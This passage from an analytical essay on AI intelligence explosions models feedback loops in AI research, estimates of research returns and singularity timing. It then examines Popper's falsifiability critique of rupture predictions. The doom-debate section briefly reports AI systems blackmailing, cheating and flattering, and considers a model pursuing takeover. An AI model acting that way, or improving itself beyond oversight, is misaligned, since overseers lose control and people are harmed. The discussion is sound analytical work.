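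Premise 5, that superintelligence will quickly transform society, has received the least argument. Chalmers covers it in one sentence, saying that AI++ would have "an enormous impact on the world". He is probably right about the size of the impact, but he does not say how quickly it would come, and people and institutions can be slow to adopt even very useful machines. Thorstad asks why greater intelligence should bring godlike powers, but says little else about the premise.

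The premise may not depend on an intelligence explosion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, it could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, even without a software feedback loop. If so, a sceptic could not defend the continuity view by pointing to diminishing returns to self-improvement alone. They would also have to show that AI will not replace researchers on that scale, or that discoveries will pile up faster than anyone can use them. Despite his doubts about superintelligence, Williams says on The Good Fight's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* that he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time.

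## When feedback produces runaway growth

Premise 3 of the argument, that each gain in ability will bring a further gain of comparable size, is a claim about the strength of a feedback loop. Modellers make it exact with one equation. If A is AI capability on some numerical scale, then

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by 2^p.

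### Below, at and above an exponent of 1

If p is 0, capability has no effect on the speed of progress, and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, better AI speeds up progress, but doubling A less than doubles the speed. The curve keeps getting steeper while its percentage growth rate falls, so AI would be improving AI without runaway growth. At p = ½, for example, A grows roughly with the square of time.

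When p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it grows, and growth is exponential at the rate k. When p is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles that speed, and growth is hyperbolic.

To find the date on which the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity, divide both sides of the equation by A^p and integrate from the starting level A₀. For p above 1, the result is

A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p) = (p − 1)kt

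The right side grows steadily with time. The left side can't keep up, because A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A rises, so the difference never gets larger than A₀^(1−p). The two sides can therefore stay equal only until

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)g)

where g = kA₀^(p−1) is the growth rate at the start. As t approaches t*, A goes to infinity. The date depends on only two numbers, the initial growth rate and the amount by which p exceeds 1.

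Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through a case with p = 1.39 and initial growth of 0.154 a month, the rate at which capability would double every 4.5 months if nothing sped up. The formula reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months. Compared with exponential growth from the same start, capability as a multiple of its initial level goes as follows:

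| Months | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 |
| 15 | 10 | 380 |
| 16 | 12 | 4,100 |

After three months the curves are 5% apart, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. After a year they differ by a factor of four, and almost all of the hyperbola's rise will come in the last few weeks.

The date is sensitive to small choices. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.94 months in this example. Li and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity at 19.0 months instead. They present both dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

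### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can measure p directly. Most recent models derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology, known as the idea production function:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put λ below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, an effect called "stepping on toes".

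The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the problem illustrated by the fished-out pond in Thorstad's objection. If β were 0, a team of fixed size could keep up the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, the same team adds a fixed absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth halves every time A doubles.

With human researchers, L grows slowly and any β above 0 eventually wears progress down unless the workforce keeps expanding. Automation changes this, because AI software also determines how much research labour there is. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power devoted to research. Then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

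dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the original growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Each improvement enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, and uses up an easy idea, which subtracts β. The exponent is above 1 when λ > β, that is, when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The worked example uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives p = 1.39.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes r for the growth exponent p, while most other authors use r for λ/β. With r = λ/β, p − 1 = β(r − 1), so p and r both equal 1 at the threshold but differ elsewhere unless β = 1. They nearly coincide in the worked example (1.39 and 1.386) only because β is close to 1.

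Ord also points out that this kind of model describes an explosion in efficiency or labour, not intelligence. More copies of the same AI researcher can run on the same chips, but none is cleverer than the original. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also spend its time making its successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers estimate r from past progress. When software improves at a constant percentage rate, growth in research effort must be exactly offsetting the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Jones's equation then reduces to

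r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presented early estimates of r and methods for estimating it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares software progress in several areas of computing with the number of human researchers in the field. It finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

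The best-known recent figures are in a working paper of September 2026 by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, the paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If similar returns persisted under full automation, AI progress could speed up tenfold in about a year and a half.

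Li and colleagues reproduce the arithmetic. Each doubling takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months. The infinitely many remaining doublings bring the total to only 19 months. Going from a roughly tenfold acceleration to infinite capability would therefore take less than two months, which is a good reason to stop trusting the formula well before the 19-month point.

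The estimates are also much less certain than a single central figure suggests. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values are above 1, but the range extends below 1. They used the number of published papers as one measure of research effort, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, residual connections are a standard component of language models but owe a lot to computer vision research. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

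Their other method uses figures for OpenAI since late 2022. On their central estimates, computing power for research grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If, as they suggest, computing power makes up two-thirds of research input and labour one-third, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, this time just below the threshold.

Computing power could matter even more once the loop is running on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill show that, under a common assumption about how labour and computing power combine, only labour's one-third share would then contribute to the feedback. This would divide every estimate of r by three, putting them all below 1. With λ and β as in the worked example, p would fall from 1.39 to about 0.46, and capability would grow a little more slowly than the square of time. The two versions of the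 model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* give different results on whether labour can replace computing power well enough to avoid this reduction.

The separate values of λ and β are uncertain too. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating one another's work. Steady historical growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so a more conventional λ of 1 fits the same history if β is about 0.72. The exponent is then 1.28, and the formula reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 17.

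The date changes much more when p is close to 1, because t* has p − 1 in its denominator. At p = 1.04, the example would take more than thirteen years. Li and colleagues cite a 90% interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094 and fit a probability distribution to it. That distribution gives r a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the waiting time has a median of 17.3 months, a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. The average waiting time is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 give such distant dates.

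They also ask what happens if improvements arrive at random moments instead of continuously. In their model, luck affects when an explosion occurs but not whether it does, because an explosion is certain when r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. If each new idea improves AI by 1%, nine explosions in ten arrive after 15.5 to 17.9 months. If each idea doubles capability, the range widens to 9.7–31.9 months.

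The underlying model may also be wrong. Jones wrote it for whole economies, in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but modellers now apply it to workforces that might grow a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill point out that it has no hard limit on how much research can run in parallel. With enough researchers, it would predict infinite progress in five minutes, but even infinitely many brilliant engineers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

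### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

That wait is central to Ord's August 2026 paper. He shows that growth can eventually overtake every exponential without reaching infinity on a finite date. The standard equation does not separate these two kinds of growth.

He first replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Each small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A). Adding these times gives the total time for A to reach infinity, which is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. A singularity also requires the integral to be finite, which is a stricter condition.

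Growth with a rising percentage rate need not end in a singularity, though power laws can make it seem so, because those with p above 1 meet both requirements and the rest meet neither. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage rate rises without limit, but the integral is infinite. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially, as in the sequence 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million. A quickly becomes very large but is finite on every date.

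This form could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred it to the hyperbolic version because he found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". On its own, though, A log A is a narrow exception that a little duplication of effort could easily upset.

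The exception becomes the normal case when Ord accounts for AI improving in rounds, one new model at a time. If capability is Aₙ after n rounds, the next round adds a finite amount f(Aₙ), so capability is still finite after any finite number of rounds. Even if f(A) = A², which produces a singularity in the continuous equation, growth in rounds of equal length is only doubly exponential. Capability could reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds were completed before then.

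It can do so only if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, Tₙ, and proves that capability has a singularity exactly when both of these hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

A singularity requires the generation times to have a finite sum, not just to shrink towards zero. If they halve each time, the sum is finite. If they fall as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the sum grows without limit, and there is no singularity however large the gains. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies capability by 2^A, an enormous gain, but the generation times fall only as 1/n, so there is no singularity. In another, each round adds a smaller amount than the last (1/n), but the generation times fall slightly faster,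 as 1/n^1.01, so there is a singularity.

A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

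If every generation takes two years, the result is ordinary exponential growth, not a singularity. This might happen if building the new chips always takes two years, even though the AI systems finish their designs sooner each time. Computers would then be four times as fast after four years and 1,024 times as fast after twenty.

A more realistic case lies between these two. If the rounds halve in length as Solomonoff supposed but can never take less than a month, the first five doublings take just under four years, and speed then doubles every month. There is still no singularity, but a year later speed is about 130,000 times its original level.

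Generation time is different from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If every round takes three months but the gains keep growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero with no singularity. Li and colleagues prove that, for the equation behind the worked example, capability never becomes infinite if improvements take a fixed time, however short, to reach the AI research workforce. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, growth is still faster than exponential, and the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

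Generation times could fall a long way. Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so they could keep speeding up the loop. Ord accepts that they might speed it up substantially but thinks generation times are highly unlikely to approach zero. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but improvements to the main training process take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements quickly if the rest stayed the same.

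### Loops between sectors

Software research is only one of the activities that feed back on AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which discoveries and automation in one make research in the others more productive. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one field speeds up research in another. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run more software. Economic feedback occurs when higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

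A network can therefore explode even if none of its sectors would do so alone. Suppose that a 1% gain in software leads to further gains of 0.7% in software and 0.5% in chips, and that a 1% gain in chips leads to further gains of 0.7% in chips and 0.5% in software. Software's gains would shrink if it had only its own feedback, from 1% to 0.7%, then 0.49% and so on. But if both sectors gain 1% together, each gains 1.2% in the next round and 1.44% in the one after that. An r below 1 for software would therefore not rule out an explosion in the network.

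In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. The result survives bottlenecks if further tasks are automated fast enough, but this is a substantial assumption because it requires that people soon stop being necessary at the slowest steps. Ord's theorem also applies. Growth can reach infinity only if all the rounds that sustain it become vanishingly short, and the wider loop passes through laboratories and factories, where generation times are long. The six-year figure is easier to believe as a sign of rapid acceleration than as a date for a singularity.

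Feedback can weaken as well as strengthen, and people can partly control which happens. Li and colleagues calculate what would happen if AI companies moved a growing share of their automated workforce out of capability research and into other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share would only postpone the singularity, but in their worked example, a growing share produces exponential growth instead if it reaches 47% when capability is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times today's level.

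### Infinity and rupture

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. According to Li and colleagues, Chan and his co-authors treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where their model breaks down. The formula describes only part of the curve, as an exponential describes only the early growth of bacteria in a dish. Some factor the equation leaves out must begin to limit growth before t*.

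Many things could limit this growth, and most would do so long before AI reached the limits of intelligence itself. Silicon chips may stop improving far below what physics allows, and neural networks may be far from the best way to use them. Training data may lack information about skills that people rarely write down. The first systems in the chain may have some limitation that their successors inherit and cannot overcome.

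Some measures could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which would become infinite if the system's accuracy reached 100%. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat similarly, so an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. A mathematical singularity in such a measure could therefore have little effect on people's lives.

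Ord finds a scenario without a singularity quite plausible. In it, human researchers drive exponential growth at first. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

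Whether such a finite rise would amount to a rupture depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. In the worked example, capability reaches 32 times its starting level after about twelve months, while the old exponential trend would have taken twenty-two and a half. If improvement stopped there, the explosion would have produced that progress about ten months early, which is easily compatible with the continuity view. If the ceiling were a billion times the starting level, and the formula held that far, the same process would compress more than eleven years of progress into less than seventeen months.

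GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of the Chan paper, defines the explosion in these finite terms, as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. An explosion in this sense doesn't require an exponent above 1. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, so society gets a decade of AI progress every year. That would be a sharp break in the history of AI, but it would become a rupture in society only if people and institutions put the new abilities to use at a similar speed. None of these equations includes a term for the speed of adoption.

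## What evidence could count against a predicted rupture

It is much less clear what evidence would show that a predicted break in history was wrong than what would show an error in a growth exponent, which a modeller can re-estimate with better data. Critics often call the prediction unfalsifiable for this reason.

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the test of whether a theory is scientific, after comparing Einstein's relativity with the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he admired Einstein for taking a risk. Relativity implied that massive bodies bend light, which seemed very unlikely under the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 observations could have refuted it. By contrast, Popper could think of no human behaviour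 that Freud's and Adler's theories would fail to explain.

An unfalsifiable claim can still be meaningful and even true. Popper used falsifiability to separate science from non-science, and he accepted that untestable theories can be enlightening. "Somebody will one day find life on another planet" is a clear sentence that one discovery would prove, but no number of barren planets would refute it. Similarly, a single rupture would prove the claim that AI will someday cause one and refute the claim that none will ever come, but no number of years without a rupture would refute the first or prove the second. So an undated singularity claim is harder to refute than its denial, whichever of them is true.

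### Where the difficulty comes from

Some versions of the claim have deadlines too distant for their first readers to see them pass. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive.

Kurzweil gives a date for the Singularity but leaves the threshold vague. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes his forecast that "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045" and calls his Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". Suppose most people in 2045 wear a device that answers their questions before they finish asking. Kurzweil could count that as success, while a sceptic could say the device is just a very good search engine, and they would have no way to measure the size of a mind to settle the disagreement.

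Vinge's definition creates a different problem. If our models stop working at the singularity, the claim implies nothing specific about what comes afterwards, so later events cannot contradict it on their own. But accurate forecasts of those events would count against it. If forecasters wrote down detailed predictions for 2036 today and most came true, Altman was wrong to say in 2025 that we were past the event horizon, at least if he meant Vinge's kind of horizon.

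A rupture would also be a single event with nothing obvious to compare it to. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, reproduces Popper's example of someone who has watched only one caterpillar and, however carefully they watched, could not predict that it would become a butterfly. Kurzweil's law has the same weakness because he draws it from a single history.

Whether earlier upheavals are evidence against a predicted rupture depends on the definition of a rupture. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of people, crops and diseases after 1492, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He concludes that history contains no true singularities, because institutions eventually absorbed each shock. That sets a very high bar. European states and markets absorbed the shock of 1492, but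 the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive it. If their collapse counts as a rupture, history has already had at least one, and another would be less surprising.

Finally, a forecaster can explain every miss as a delay. Popper thought Marxism began as a testable theory and that its followers ruined it by explaining away its failed predictions. Marx expected the socialist revolution to come first in England, the most advanced capitalist country. When it came in Russia, some Marxists credited Lenin's genius for skipping a stage, although the theory holds that impersonal economic forces, not talented individuals, drive history (McDonough 2021, *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*). A forecaster whose singularity doesn't arrive on time can likewise blame a shortage of chips, a new regulation or one missing algorithm.

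Such excuses are sometimes true. Postponing the predicted date is fair if the forecaster also makes a new prediction that could fail, for example that progress will speed up within a year of new chip factories opening. A forecaster who changes only the date has learned nothing. Chalmers listed his defeaters in advance, but someone would still have to show that a given war or shortage was severe enough to count.

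### Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge

Popper also had a more general objection to predicting history, which applies even to forecasts with clear dates and thresholds. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the belief that history follows laws or rhythms from which people can work out what comes next. His preface sets out the refutation in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
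2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism is aiming at something impossible.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper defends it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the preface, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet was and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery. Popper admitted that his short defence was not a strict proof. He said he had one elsewhere, which he eventually published in 1982. It shows that no scientific predictor, whether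 a person or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. He adds that people who learn of a prediction can keep it from coming true. Capitalists could read Marx, learn what was wrong with capitalism and fix enough of it to avoid a revolution. A government that read Good or Bostrom might likewise restrict AI research and so prevent the intelligence explosion they described.

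This argument seems to apply especially well to the singularity claim, which is a prediction about the growth of knowledge. Perone made the connection in 2017 in *The same old historicism, now on AI*. He accepted Kurzweil's predictions as personal views of the future but objected to futurists who treated them as science.

But Popper's reasoning is about the content of future discoveries, and people can predict how fast a field will move without knowing what its researchers will discover. In 1971 nobody could have explained how to make the chips of 2014, but anyone who trusted Moore's law could have estimated how many transistors they would hold. The pace of discovery depends partly on money, researchers and computing power, which people can forecast to some extent. The basic singularity claim is about pace and scale, so step 2 does not rule it out.

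Popper also limited the argument himself in the same preface, where he allows predictions that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". Most models of self-improvement make this kind of prediction: if AI does all the research and the returns ratio r stays above 1, progress will accelerate. A forecast that those conditions will hold in a particular year is much more vulnerable to his argument, because it depends on whether researchers overcome obstacles that nobody has met yet. Kurzweil's law is vulnerable too, since he extends it to the 2040s almost without conditions.

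So the argument weakens only precise, unconditional versions of the claim. McDonough similarly thinks that, among Popper's original targets, it refutes Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Oswald Spengler, who relied on an intuitive sense of a culture's destiny. Keeping the claim vague to avoid the argument is a weak defence, though, for people who want governments and investors to act on it.

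The prediction horizon matches Popper's view that people cannot foresee what greater knowledge will bring. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity in a "border zone" between what Popper called technological prediction and what he condemned as prophecy. Supporters of the singularity treat it both as a future product of human ingenuity and as proof of how little human reason can grasp.

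The continuity view is also vulnerable because it relies on a prediction about the growth of knowledge. Someone who says that AI will take decades to spread because electricity did assumes that nobody will discover a much faster way to put AI to use.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The best-known recent charge of unfalsifiability targets a related claim, that superintelligent AI will kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and begin their essay by saying that critics accuse their work of endangering the world. Their commercial interest in the answer is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to reject it.

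Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with alien goals and will wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also makes predictions about current systems. They agree that demanding to see an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligences will do.

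Barnett and colleagues also accuse the book of handling evidence unevenly. It cites cases of AI systems blackmailing, cheating and flattering as support for the theory, but treats friendly behaviour as weak evidence against it because companies train their models to seem friendly. The critics compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office.

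Much of this is irrelevant to the singularity claim, because a rupture could come from AI with benevolent goals. But the demand for earlier predictions also applies here. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion should be able to say what the last few years before it would look like, and how they would differ from ordinary rapid progress.

The criticism of a sharp line between "before" and "after" applies only partly to a predicted rupture. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage, and they compare AI in that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. Engineers could use that stage to find and correct problems. But the middle stage counts against a rupture only if it lasts, and gradual growth can still be fast. In the earlier hyperbolic example, capability passes through every level from 26 to 380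 times its starting point in three months.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers Mechanize's essay almost line by line. S.K. mainly argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so even a model with takeover as a goal would gain nothing by trying. Both sides should therefore expect today's models to behave mostly well, and that behaviour is not evidence for either side. This defence is reasonable, but if current systems reveal little about future ones, the blackmail and cheating that Yudkowsky and Soares list also reveal little.

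A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to Barnett and colleagues' essay that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical". If the premises are true and the reasoning is valid, the conclusion is true even if no one can test it directly. This is right, but the premises then need evidence. The argument for a rupture has five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third.

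People inside the laboratories could measure an intelligence explosion as it happened, because the feedback loop has to run for a while before it produces anything extraordinary. Defenders of the doom argument sometimes add that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner playing the best chess program, for example, can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. But the intelligence explosion is more like an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, because an astronomer who expects the impact can also say where the asteroid will be next week.

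### What would refute the continuity view

The continuity view is easier to refute in principle than the singularity claim, because a single rupture would refute it. In practice, its holders can explain away contrary evidence about as easily as their opponents can, because its definition puts no number on the word "comparable". They count the Industrial Revolution as normal, although it changed how most people in the industrial countries lived and worked. If AI did as much in fifteen years, one sceptic might admit the view was wrong and another might call the change an unusually fast industrial revolution.

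Some sceptics have proposed tests, but mostly of AI's capability. Marcus listed ten tasks, and Thorstad asked for a plausible measure on which machine intelligence has grown exponentially. AI could meet both tests without changing society any faster than electricity did. Barnett and colleagues, who don't think there is a sharp line between before and after the singularity, don't say what would change their minds.

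Both sides could easily name evidence that would count against their view. A holder of the continuity view could say, for example, that they will give it up if world output grows by more than 20% a year for three years running. At that rate the world economy would double in under four years, which no earlier technology has come close to achieving. Believers in a rupture could name a date and a growth figure, and agree to admit that no rupture has come if growth is still below that figure by then. In Popper's terms, both sides have to lay down the "criteria of refutation" beforehand.

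Betting can make people commit, but it works badly here. In the same forum discussion, a commenter who worried about AI pointed out that winnings would be useless after "crazy AI stuff" had happened, so the sceptic would have to pay first and collect later if life was still normal. The commenter suggested that the sceptic pay $1,000 now and receive $2,000 plus interest in 2035. The sceptic estimated that shares might nearly double in real terms by then, allowed for a one-in-four chance of not being paid, and concluded that the bet was worth making only for at least 2.56 times the stake in real terms. Such odds depend on trust and the stock market as well as on each person's view of AI.

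### How far evidence should move belief

Most evidence about AI will not refute either view outright, but it can still make one of them more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of a rupture and a 95% chance of continuity. Then AI systems do something impressive, which had a probability of 0.8 if a rupture was coming and 0.6 if it was not. The new probability of a rupture is

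(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.61 ≈ 6.6%

The event is just what someone who expects a rupture would predict, and it hardly matters, because it was likely anyway. If it had a probability of only 0.1 under continuity, the calculation becomes

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

What matters is the ratio of the two probabilities. It is 1.33 in the first case and 8 in the second.

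How strongly an event counts against a sceptic's view therefore depends on what that sceptic predicted. OpenAI's October mathematics papers are strong evidence against the prediction that AI was about to stall, but they give someone who expected brilliant AI and slow social change much less reason to reconsider.

Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent events, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise the probability from 5% to about 48%. But ten record scores in one year are far from independent, since most of them reflect the same few improvements in the underlying models. Counting each one separately would greatly overstate the probability.

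The absence of expected evidence also counts against a rupture. If the first kind of event fails to happen, the probability of a rupture falls from 5% to 2.6%, and if the second kind fails to happen, it falls to 1.2%. A claim with no firm deadline can lose support in this way. For example, Li and colleagues put the chance that r is above 1 at 74%. If AI did all the research for five years and no explosion came, their model implies that this chance would fall to about 30%, and after ten years to about 17%. This would not refute the theory, but few people would have much reason to believe it. The test works only if both sides agree on when AI started doing all the research, because otherwise a believer could always say that it had not yet started.

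Bayes' rule also clarifies the demand for extraordinary evidence. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, demands such evidence for the doom argument and criticizes the book for offering thought experiments instead. Thorstad demands it for the intelligence explosion. An extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a high likelihood ratio. Raising a probability from 5% to 50% takes a ratio of 19, and raising it from 0.1% to 50% takes a ratio of 999.

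The demand is correct, but it does not settle how low the prior should be. People who think that history contains no ruptures will start low, and people who count the conquest of the Americas or the Industrial Revolution as one will start higher. Evidence that takes one person from 5% to 30% would take another from 30% to 77%. The demand can also be misused by lowering the probability of a rupture because an argument for it is bad, when a bad argument should leave the probability unchanged.

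### The "Three Lenses" tests

Makrehchi is one of the few writers to list observations that would separate the two views. He proposes five tests:

| Test | Result that favours continuity | Result that favours a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models keep predicting AI performance | The models fail abruptly in many areas |
| Self-improvement | Systems improve only with human oversight | Systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without it |
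| Governance | Audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit AI | Synthetic data and abundant computing power remove the limits |
| Absorption | Labour markets, education and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

A useful test has a result that is likely on one view and unlikely on the other. The governance test does poorly by this standard. Harm can grow faster than oversight in an ordinary technological revolution, as it did when factories injured workers for decades before labour law adequately protected them. A rupture could also be mostly beneficial, with new cures arriving faster than hospitals could use them. The test measures how dangerous AI is, which is worth knowing but is a separate question from whether a rupture is happening.

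The resource test has a similar weakness. An explosion in software could happen on a fixed stock of chips, with computing power scarce throughout. In that case the test would indicate continuity until very late. And if chips became abundant, society might still take decades to use them.

Scaling models predict an AI system's performance from the computing power and data used to build it. Makrehchi treats their success as a sign of normal progress, but Kurzweil bases his singularity on smooth, predictable curves, so he would expect them to succeed too. The models would also fail if AI progress suddenly stopped, and it would be strange to count that as evidence for a singularity. Using the models as a test works better if only failures in which AI improves much faster than predicted count as such evidence. Even then, the test covers changes in AI capability but not in society.

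The self-improvement test is more useful, because it checks the mechanism behind the intelligence explosion. The continuity view also allows for self-improvement, though, because the gains would still shrink if r were below 1. The condition about human oversight is also a poor guide to speed, since a company could require a person to approve every change throughout an explosion. A more informative test would hold computing power roughly constant and measure whether progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. An explosion driven by software requires this speedup, while the continuity view is compatible with either result.

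Only the absorption test measures what the two views disagree about. The continuity view predicts that institutions will adapt over years, and institutions overwhelmed within months would be a rupture almost by definition. Makrehchi does not say how many institutions would have to fail, or how badly, and a change that took eighteen months would fall between his two results. Agreeing on numbers in advance could fill those gaps. The bigger drawback is that the test can give a clear result only once the rupture has begun.

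## Why acceleration is hard to detect while it happens

A warning that comes only when institutions fail is too late to be much use. An earlier warning would have to come from measurements of AI capability over time, where an explosion should appear as a percentage growth rate that keeps rising. But a rising rate looks almost the same as a steady one until the measurements cover a fairly long period, and most of the rise may be over by then.

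### Three curves through the same points

On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies capability by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upwards and S-shaped growth bends downwards. To tell which kind of growth AI is following, an analyst has to measure the bend. At first the bend grows with the square of time, so a record half as long shows only about a quarter as much.

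Suppose capability starts at 1% of its eventual ceiling and initially grows at 0.154 a month, as in the earlier worked example. After fifteen months it has risen 9.4-fold, while an exponential with the same start has risen tenfold. Measurements with a 10% error could not distinguish the two curves, so they could not show whether growth would eventually level off.

The hyperbola in that example diverges from the exponential sooner, but an analyst who doesn't know the initial growth rate has to estimate it from the same data. The exponential that best fits the first six months grows at about 0.19 a month instead of 0.154, and it stays within about 3% of the hyperbola over those months. By month twelve, the fitted exponential is too low by a factor of almost three.

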